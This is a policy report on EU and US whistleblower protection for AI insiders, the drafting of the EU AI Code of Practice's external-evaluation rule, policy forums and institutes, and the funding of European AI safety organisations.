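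A contract cannot waive a whistleblower's rights under the EU Whistleblower Directive. Whistleblowers may disclose confidential information, including trade secrets, if they have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal the breach. They aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime. An agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI could not stop an employee from reporting a breach under the Directive, though it might prevent other criticism of the company.

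If a company dismisses a whistleblower, she has to show that she made a report and suffered a disadvantage. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds. In a dispute like the one between Tomek Korbak and OpenAI over the reason for his dismissal, the company would have to prove its account if a European court heard the case and the employee's internal warnings concerned a breach of EU law. The company could still win, because reporting a breach doesn't excuse unrelated misconduct.

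### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. From the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the process works as follows:

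1. The insider writes a report in any official EU language, attaches documents if she has them, and can leave out her name.
2. She gets access to a secure inbox, where she can follow the case and answer questions while remaining anonymous.
3. Three designated staff members receive the reports, and the AI Office confirms receipt within seven days.
4. The Office refers cases outside its remit to a suitable national channel. It needs her consent before it shares identifying information with third parties.
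5. It investigates possible breaches of the AI Act and tells her the results within three months, or six at most.

AIWI says that no other regulator in the world had a channel specifically for AI insiders. It advised the AI Office on the drafting, so it is not neutral. It also says it cannot verify how well the confidentiality rules work in practice, and it recommends that insiders see a lawyer before they send anything.

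The AI Office also accepts two kinds of formal complaint under the AI Act. The European Commission describes Article 85 complaints in its *AI Act Complaints Tool* and Article 89 complaints in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model.

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
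|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems the Office supervises | Yes |
| Article 85 complaint | Any person or organisation | AI systems the Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers | No |
| Article 89 complaint | Downstream providers | The duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

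Downstream providers may hesitate to use their complaint route. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the company they complain about can see the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. A start-up would therefore have to put its own name to an accusation against a supplier it depends on.

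None of the three routes seems to fit an independent researcher who suspects that a company has skipped a required evaluation. The researcher has no professional connection to the company and no product built on its model, and Article 85 complaints do not cover the duties in question.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, request access to their models and evaluate them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An industry expert quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a single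 fine.

These powers make an insider's report more useful to the AI Office than to an external evaluator. If the engineer tells the Office that the last biological test was out of date, the Office can demand the test report, check which version of the model the company tested, and ask for access to the current one. An evaluator with the same tip could only ask the company to cooperate.

The AI Office unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July 2026, about as many as Apollo Research had in Europe. On an undated page, the European Commission puts the Office's total staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act requires the Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. With so few specialists to cover every frontier developer,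 a precise report with documents will probably be more effective than a general warning.

### Paris, Berlin, London and San Francisco

An employee of a model developer in Paris has the strongest position of the four people considered here. She can report through her company's internal channel, to a French authority or to the AI Office, and her employer would have to justify any later dismissal. The Défenseur des droits, an independent French authority, supports whistleblowers and passes on complaints it cannot handle. Her main uncertainty is whether French courts would readily apply the national statute to the AI Act.

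A self-employed contractor in Berlin has the same basic protection. Ending his contract early because of his report counts as retaliation. But a company only has to open its internal channel to its own workers, so he may have to report to an authority. Germany's Federal Office of Justice runs an external reporting office that also advises people on protection before they report. Koivula and Koch think he would be protected even if he worked under a non-EU contract. AIWI describes the protection more narrowly, as covering people whose contracts are subject to EU law, so a contractor for an American company should have a lawyer check whether he is covered before he reports.

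Employees in London can report to the AI Office, but the EU Whistleblower Directive does not bind the United Kingdom. They have to rely on British employment law, though Koivula and Koch believe the Directive would protect those with an EU employment contract. The Directive therefore leaves out many of the Europeans who know most about frontier models, including Google DeepMind's staff in London.

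An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. If her company sells its model in the EU, the AI Office can investigate and fine the company, but cannot stop it from firing her. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* makes the same point about American workers in general.

American law may not fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California protects employees who report violations of federal, state or local law, which doesn't obviously include a breach of an EU regulation. American law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer when they report a suspected violation. This doesn't cover disclosures to a regulator in Brussels, so the engineer could be sued for attaching a confidential test report. AIWI notes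 that she might qualify for protection through the SEC, the American financial regulator, if her company had materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

Her best protection is therefore to stay anonymous, which is difficult when only a few colleagues have seen the evidence. The companies with the most capable models employ most of their researchers in places like hers.

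### A danger that breaks no rule

Suppose a researcher in Paris warns that a new training method will make it impossible to monitor her company's future models through their written reasoning. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, but nothing like this. At first sight, the Directive doesn't protect her, because she is reporting a danger rather than a breach.

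The researcher has two possible answers. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the company may be in breach if it ignored the problem. She also needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information falls within the Directive's scope, even if she turns out to be wrong. Both answers are weaker if the company studied the danger, decided to accept it and recorded its reasons. She would then be disagreeing with a judgement about risk, and would find it hard to say which rule the company had broken.

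Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of its models. Such risks have already led to harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The AI Office accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects. When it launched the tool, it invited reports on activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they breach the Act. The researcher can send her warning and receive a reply, and the Office promises to keep her identity confidential. If her employer finds out anyway, she may have no claim under the Directive. A member state could give its own workers more protection, because the Directive allows national laws to go further.

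### California and the federal bill

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law the state adopted in 2025, can protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would give them six years to bring a claim. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up the original bill through unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to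 Legal 500.

If tests show that a model can help make biological weapons and the company releases it without further safeguards, an employee who reports this would have a good case under the federal bill, SB 53 or EU law. If a chatbot reinforces the delusions of some vulnerable users, the federal bill would probably fit best. The harm might be too small for SB 53, and in the EU the employee would have to connect it to a prohibited practice or another duty under the Act.

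### Proposals and gaps

The Institute for Law & AI identifies three main choices in drafting a whistleblower law: whether to create an official reporting channel, which disclosures to protect, and whether to ban contracts that waive the protection. The EU has a reporting channel and bans waivers, but its law is weaker on which disclosures it protects. The institute recommends that American lawmakers also protect reports of serious risks even when no law has been broken.

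A very broad whistleblower law could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who then "discloses" them. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help people who want to misuse it. Both concerns are much stronger for public disclosures than for confidential reports to a regulator. The EU could therefore protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to the AI Office, while keeping stricter conditions for going public. The Office would then have to handle more disagreements about risk, which would be hard with its present staff.

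Digital Magazin, a German online publication, points to the risk of informal retaliation. The Directive prohibits ostracism and blacklisting, but a whistleblower may never learn why other companies stopped offering her work. The magazine also notes that independent researchers have much less protection than people with a contract, although they find many of the flaws in AI models.

The AI Office offers whistleblowers no rewards, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay people whose information leads to penalties. Koivula and Koch credit the SEC's programme with more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. A European employee can claim compensation for retaliation, but one with valuable company shares may not want to risk them on a lawsuit that could last years.

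Digital Magazin also found no reliable figures on how many reports the AI Office had received, how quickly it had answered or how many cases it had closed. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports and investigations. The AI Office could publish similar totals for its own tool.

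## What policy forums and policy institutes do

A regulator can act on an insider's report most easily when a company has broken a rule. Policy forums and policy institutes try to influence the people who write these rules. They bring opposing parties together, draft texts, lend experts to governments, train newcomers and publish joint demands.

### What counts as a policy forum

A policy forum aims to produce agreement or an exchange of views, so it needs other people to take part, whereas a policy institute can write a report on its own. A campaign group starts with a demand and looks for supporters. An industry body represents its member companies, and an official network consists of states or their agencies.

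| Organisation or meeting | Main product | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Conferences in Paris | Policy forum |
| Athens Roundtable | Regular meetings on AI and the law | Policy forum run by a policy institute |
| RUSI's expert workshops | A shared framework for secure access | Temporary forum run by a policy institute |
| GovAI | Research, advice and training | Policy institute |
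| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice to the British government | Policy institute |
| Simon Institute | Advice and training for diplomats | Policy institute |
| ControlAI | Public and political support for binding rules | Campaign group |
| Frontier Model Forum | Common positions of AI companies | Industry body |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Joint work by state institutes | Official network |

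Despite its name, the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, but it still influences how others think about evaluation. Hurel and colleagues credit it with setting out three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's own results, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that it lacks. All three are services to the developer, and none involves checking whether the company kept its promises.

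The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met there for the AI Action Summit, and a second in Paris a year later. It also makes recommendations. If its recommendations became more important than its conferences, it would be closer to a policy institute.

The Future Society has run the Athens Roundtable since 2019. The December 2024 meeting took place in Paris, at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Future Society itself is a policy institute, because it also produces research and advice that don't depend on the meeting.

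In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that the British government set up a system for reporting AI incidents. It did not need companies' agreement to make that recommendation. The Simon Institute is harder to classify because it also organises discussions among diplomats in Geneva. This report classes it as a policy institute because it mainly helps diplomats understand AI and prepare for negotiations, which is particularly useful to countries with small delegations.

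By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported the call by ControlAI, based in London, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI talks to many politicians to win support for a position it already holds. Unlike a campaign, a forum can fail because its participants leave without agreeing on anything.

### Rivals in one room

RUSI's workshops in late 2025 brought together staff of AI companies, outside evaluators and security specialists, who often disagree about how much a company should reveal. Participants developed the matrix of access and risks during the sessions and commented on drafts between sessions. They and other experts reviewed the paper in January and February 2026, and RUSI published it in May. In it, Hurel and colleagues thank Markus Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, among others.

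The workshops gave evaluators and companies a common vocabulary for arguments about access. Hurel and colleagues also want shared standards for putting secure access into practice, and regular revisions as threats and laws change. But no company had to adopt any of this. The review was also less independent than a normal peer review, because some reviewers had helped develop the work they reviewed.

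GovAI holds smaller, private meetings. On 11 September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group brought together 10 to 15 experts to discuss Britain's place in international AI policy, including whether it could mediate between the United States and China. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants can therefore admit doubts that their employers would not want published, but outsiders cannot find out whether anyone changed their mind.

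GovAI also held a closed reception in Paris on 7 February 2025 about the role of outsiders in companies' safety frameworks. In November, it invited speakers from the British government, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the evaluator Faculty to discuss the two years since the Bletchley summit. GovAI lists these events among its notable engagements but does not say that they changed policy.

### Lending and training experts

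An institute can also influence a text by helping to write it. Anderljung of GovAI helped write the Code of Practice, and some of his colleagues advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on which models and companies the AI Act covers. In 2025, GovAI lent staff to the British technology department and the OECD, two of whom worked in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit.

Secondments give officials specialists sooner than they could recruit them. They also make influence hard to trace, because a seconded expert's work appears under the name of the government or international body. GovAI also advises frontier companies on their safety frameworks, for which the Code sets requirements. GovAI's staff may therefore understand what companies can realistically do, but they have working relationships with the companies the rules are meant to constrain.

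Training influences policy more slowly. GovAI's annual report gives two figures for its number of fellows in 2025, 74 and 81. Former participants have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so GovAI is training people for both sides of future negotiations between governments and AI companies.

Another 16 people completed a 12-week part-time policy course. In a survey afterwards, 90% of respondents said they would strongly recommend it. A better measure of the course's effect would be what participants did differently at work a year later. GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round in Washington for congressional and government staff, who could use what they learned straight away.

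### Joint demands

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations supported it. CeSIA in Paris and The Future Society organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce these limits. It gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. Leaving the list open made it easier for people with different worries to sign. States would still have to do the hardest work, which was to define each limit precisely and find a way to check that others were respecting it. No government was bound to respond, so the call could at most put the subject on governments'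 agenda.

Opposing groups can both use joint appeals to try to influence policy. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, including rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Six days later, 52 organisations, experts and academics opposed any delay. One of them, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), published their appeal as *Open letter* (2025).

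The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The outcome matches the executives' request on high-risk systems and their opponents' request on general-purpose models. This doesn't show that either letter changed a decision, because governments and companies were also lobbying the Commission in private.

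Shortly before that date, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her deputy for technology, Henna Virkkunen. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that they asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that companies would take the rules seriously only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate.

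SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with the risk of cyberattacks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred yet. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

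On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions covered the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluations. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report from October 2026, Virkkunen says these questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

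The Commission acted within a month and concentrated on a small group, as SaferAI had wanted. But a regulator with few specialists might well have made the same choice without the letter. A request for information is also a much milder step than the penalties the signatories had in mind.

### How the Code's rule on external evaluation changed

The drafting of the Code of Practice is a better case for studying influence, because successive drafts show what changed. The AI Act left companies considerable freedom over outside testing. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions testing the most advanced models "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which a company could read as permission to do all the testing itself.

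The AI Office began with a public consultation, which received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They then divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most serious risks. Model developers also had their own workshop on 23 October.

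Participants could comment, but 13 independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and gave them legal advice. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should organise responsibility for risk, with Anderljung as one of her vice-chairs.

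Their first draft, published on 14 November 2024, went further than the recital by requiring companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. The Decoder noticed the difference at once in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* and asked who could do the work. It also pointed out that the Commission could later make the Code binding throughout the EU. Companies therefore had reason to argue over its wording even though signing was voluntary.

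The first draft of the Code received 354 written responses. The second draft, open for comment until 15 January 2025, included a separate commitment on external risk assessment. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power on request, as well as "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that this went far beyond current practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as rewards for outsiders who find faults.

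The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 and covered external assessment before and after release. A representative of the lobby group DOT Europe told Euronews (2025) that the draft still made external assessment mandatory, although the AI Act did not. Another lobby group, CCIA, called the assessments burdensome. By contrast, Küsters, writing for the think tank Centre for European Policy, complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the role of external evaluations remained unclear. The think tank warned that American technology companies' influence could leave the Code merely approving what the companies already did.

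In April, Microsoft asked for external assessment to become optional in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders were qualified, and that no good standards existed for judging their tests. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only when a model met three conditions. Two of these resemble provisions in the final text of 10 July 2025, as summarised in the online encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

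| Microsoft's condition for encouraging external assessment | Nearest provision in the final Code |
|---|---|
| The model poses additional risks compared with existing ones | A company may skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies |
| The company lacks the expertise to assess the risks itself | None |
| The company can find qualified assessors | A company may skip external evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator |

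The similarity doesn't prove that Microsoft caused the exemptions. Other participants may have asked for them, or the drafters may have considered them necessary from the start, since a company can't comply with a rule to hire a qualified evaluator when none is available.

Microsoft's proposal would not even have encouraged a company with a strong internal team to invite outside evaluators, whereas the final Code requires the company to use them unless one of the exemptions applies. The drafters kept external evaluation as the normal requirement, although the companies argued that the Act did not require it.

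The final wording is in some ways more exact than the first draft, which left open what "sufficient" testing meant and gave no clear grounds for skipping it, so the rule was not steadily weakened throughout the process. Microsoft also failed to get harmful manipulation removed from the main list of risks, and Help Net Security reports that the Commission still expects companies to address it. Microsoft signed the Code anyway, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta refused.

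The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) thought the final Code simpler and closer to the law than early drafts, but still called the testing duties extensive and vague. By August 2026, those duties had begun to affect companies. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had sent them questions and guidance on how to carry out external evaluation.

### Does convening change rules?

People who fund or organise policy forums often assume that bringing the right people together leads to better rules. The argument for this has four premises:

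1. The participants know or control things that the others do not.
2. What they learn from one another changes the text they produce.
3. Somebody with authority adopts the text.
4. The rule would have been different without the meeting.

The RUSI workshops and the drafting of the Code both support the premise about knowledge. In each, companies knew what secrets a test might expose and evaluators knew what access a good test required, so neither group could have written a workable rule on access by itself.

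There is also evidence that participants changed the Code. The chairs wrote in the second draft that responses had led to substantial changes, and the rule on external evaluation differed in each version. But the drafters received hundreds of written comments as well as holding meetings, and a company could have sent the same objections by email without any meetings. The drafts therefore can't show how much discussion in person contributed to the changes.

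Whether an authority adopts a text depends mostly on how the process was set up. The AI Act called for a code, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission accepted the result as a way for companies to show compliance. The red-lines call and RUSI's framework had no such path into law, so someone in government would first have to choose to adopt them, however good the discussion behind them was.

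The hardest premise to establish is that the rule would have been different without the meeting. The first draft, six weeks after the opening session, already required independent testing. Later rounds may have secured exemptions and clearer wording, but the requirement itself might have come from the original consultation or from the drafters' own views. Different drafters could have followed the recital more closely and let companies choose between internal and external testing.

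The case therefore better supports the narrower claim that it matters who writes the first draft. A policy institute trying to influence a rule may achieve more by having one respected expert among the drafters than by sending ten people to the meetings. This also makes the choice of drafters a political decision, which deserves more scrutiny than the attendance list.

### The objections

Critics of policy forums rightly say that attendance does not show influence. An organisation can truthfully report that it took part in drafting the Code even if nobody used its comments, and so could nearly 1,000 others. Defenders can reply that some participants do have influence and that outsiders can look for signs of it. If an institute proposed an unusual phrase before a draft appeared and the drafters then used it, that would be reasonably good evidence, and stronger if the drafters confirmed where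 the phrase came from.

Organisations can also influence policy by blocking a change, which leaves no wording to find in the final text. Civil society groups may have helped to keep external evaluation mandatory by opposing the companies' requests. Reports that mention only successes make every participant look influential. An institute could instead publish what it asked for at each stage, including the requests that failed, so that readers could compare them with the result.

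Another objection is that companies have more staff and better access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Developers had sessions with the chairs in addition to the October 2024 workshop. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission said the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

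Large companies can also go through national governments. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying, lists seven papers on the AI Act that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. The subsidiary sent the economy ministry its objections to the second draft in February and to the third in April. The chairs also met representatives of member states, so a ministry that agreed with Microsoft could raise the same points with the chairs.

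There are good reasons to consult companies closely, but they don't explain why civil society should have less time with the drafters. The chairs may have needed separate meetings with developers to learn what the companies could do, and a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it. Access also did not always bring success, since Microsoft failed to make outside evaluation optional. The AI Office could offer both sides the same number of sessions and publish a record of what each requested.

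Drafters' future jobs are a further problem, which a check on financial interests does not cover. Nitarshan Rajkumar was a vice-chair of the group on technical ways to reduce risk. By November 2025, four months after the final Code, he was working on international policy at Anthropic, according to GovAI's account of its Bletchley event. This is not evidence that he favoured the company while drafting, but a waiting period before drafters join a company covered by the Code would protect both the process and their reputations. It might also put off some of the few people with the right expertise.

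The last objection is that work on future catastrophes draws attention away from present harms. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that in spring 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested that the code's third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, similarly complained that the draft was moving away from the Act's commitment to transparency and fundamental rights.

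The final Code only partly addresses them. Companies must always treat certain specified risks as systemic, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. For other risks, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in which the company lists possible risks, analyses them and identifies those it considers systemic. A company that underestimates a risk to fundamental rights can therefore leave it out more easily than the risk of a cyberattack.

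Defenders can point out that the Code is only one part of European law, and that the effort spent on future risks did not stop the EU from acting against manipulated sexual images. Help Net Security notes that the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after such images appeared on the platform X. The EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026.

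Policy institutes work on near-term problems as well as distant dangers. In 2025, GovAI studied how AI may change jobs and legal work as well as how it might help terrorists. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface in Berlin told Soares that labelling a chatbot as a machine does not stop it from persuading people. But drafters and regulators have limited time, and they can easily give less of it to a subject that few well-staffed organisations take up. The objection is strongest when it concerns a particular choice, such as which risks a company must always assess, because critics can then point to the wording they want changed.

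## Where the money comes from

What an organisation works on depends partly on who will pay for it. Evaluators can charge AI companies, and Apollo Research now also has investors. Policy institutes and whistleblower support organisations have little to sell, so they rely mainly on foundations, wealthy donors and governments.

### Large foundations

Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, has supported both Apollo Research and GovAI. For most of its history it worked mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and now worked with several major donors. Only part of that total went to AI, because it also covers causes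 such as global health and farm animal welfare.

A staff member called a grant investigator examines each possible grant and recommends whether to make it. Investigators often know the applicants, because funders and researchers in a small field share friends and former employers. In a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy says investigators must update a list of these ties and their financial interests at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide whether an investigator must disclose a conflict to the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Without figures on how often investigators withdraw, outsiders cannot judge how well the rules work.

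Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a June 2023 grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs. A later grant of $2,178,700 for general support brought the total to about $3.7 million. An organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, unlike a grant for one project, but it has to find new money when the grant runs out.

Apollo Research found fundraising difficult. Its *18-month update* (2024) says that it had enough money for about nine months on average, and that its leaders still spent a lot of time seeking more. They wanted donors who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis. A large donor had commissioned Apollo to propose a programme for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and Apollo's chief strategy officer was writing a long review paper to prepare for it. The review may well have helped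 the whole field, but the donor had influenced how a senior researcher spent his time before any programme existed.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, on his grants. In 2025, twelve assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders, took part in a round that recommended $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The method, the S-Process, works roughly as follows:

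1. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.
3. Tallinn states how much he values relying on each recommender's judgement.
4. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money to them and calculates a set of grants.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

In a simplified, hypothetical case, a recommender has $200,000 to allocate. She rates the value of a whistleblower group's first $100,000 at 9 and its second at 4. For a policy institute, the ratings are 6 and 5. She would give each organisation $100,000, because she expects the institute's first $100,000 to do more good than the whistleblower group's second.

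The process favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. The main panel had six recommenders, and the fairness and freedom panels had three each. The panels recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, with $307,000 coming from the freedom panel and none from the main panel. The Simon Institute's entire $400,000 came from the main panel. A committee that required broad agreement might have given either organisation much less.

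The field is small, so recommenders may have ties to applicants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a director of GovAI, sat on the main panel, which recommended nothing for GovAI. He may have stayed out of that decision, or the panel may have preferred other applicants. GovAI did receive a recommendation, but more than half of it came from an average of all the recommenders' estimates.

Some of the money comes as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges to make recipients less dependent on it, and rated applicants more favourably if they accepted one. GovAI chose to receive 25 cents for each dollar it raised from others. To claim its full pledge of $696,000, it had to raise $2,784,000 by 30 September 2026. That target is less than a quarter of what GovAI spent in 2025, so it might have raised the money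 without the pledge, in which case the pledge would have brought in few new donors.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million and to announce the results in the autumn. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first receive a Speculation Grant, an early award made before the main round ends. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had received one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The people who make these early awards therefore strongly influence which applicants the recommenders consider.

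### Documented grants

The table lists grants to European organisations. Apart from the two grants to Apollo Research, all come from SFF's 2025 round and are for general support.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Part that depends on matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | After June 2023 | $2,178,700 | – |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | – |
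| GovAI | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $565,000 | $38,000 |
| Simon Institute | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $400,000 | None |
| The Future Society | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $336,000 | None |
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $251,000 | None |
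| Center on Long-Term Risk | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $200,000 | None |

SFF's figures are recommended amounts, and a few may never have been paid. The AI Whistleblower Initiative appears in the list as OAISIS. CeSIA is not on the list, so the table has no figure for it.

These grants make up only part of each organisation's income. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff, 20% on premises and equipment, including the new London office, and 20% on other running costs. Even if GovAI claimed its whole matching pledge, Tallinn's money would cover only about 6% of one year's spending. GovAI also lists Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors but does not disclose how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether it depends on one of them.

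The American evaluator METR listed $71 million in commitments in its *Updates* for August 2026, about six times what GovAI spent in 2025 and twice what SFF recommended for all its applicants that year. METR may receive the money over several years, which would narrow the gap in annual budgets.

### Governments, companies and small donors

Governments pay for this work through grants, which support work the recipient has proposed, and contracts, which buy a service the government has specified. Apollo Research had commercial contracts with governments and AI companies in 2024. European public money also supports METR, an evaluator in California. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders.

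The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. The institute says the project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. The project can also offer computing power. Its partners include two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), along with Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each.

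By Cummings' account, OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the project, roughly a fifth of that round, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. When companies give through a public institute, researchers don't have to negotiate with them directly. But the project pays for research, so it doesn't replace money for advising whistleblowers or criticising a company's safety policy. The companies might also be less willing to contribute to a fund that paid for such criticism.

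An older fund, the AI Safety Fund, has a similar mix of donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with Tallinn and several foundations. It had more than $10 million for research and independent evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was itself winding down.

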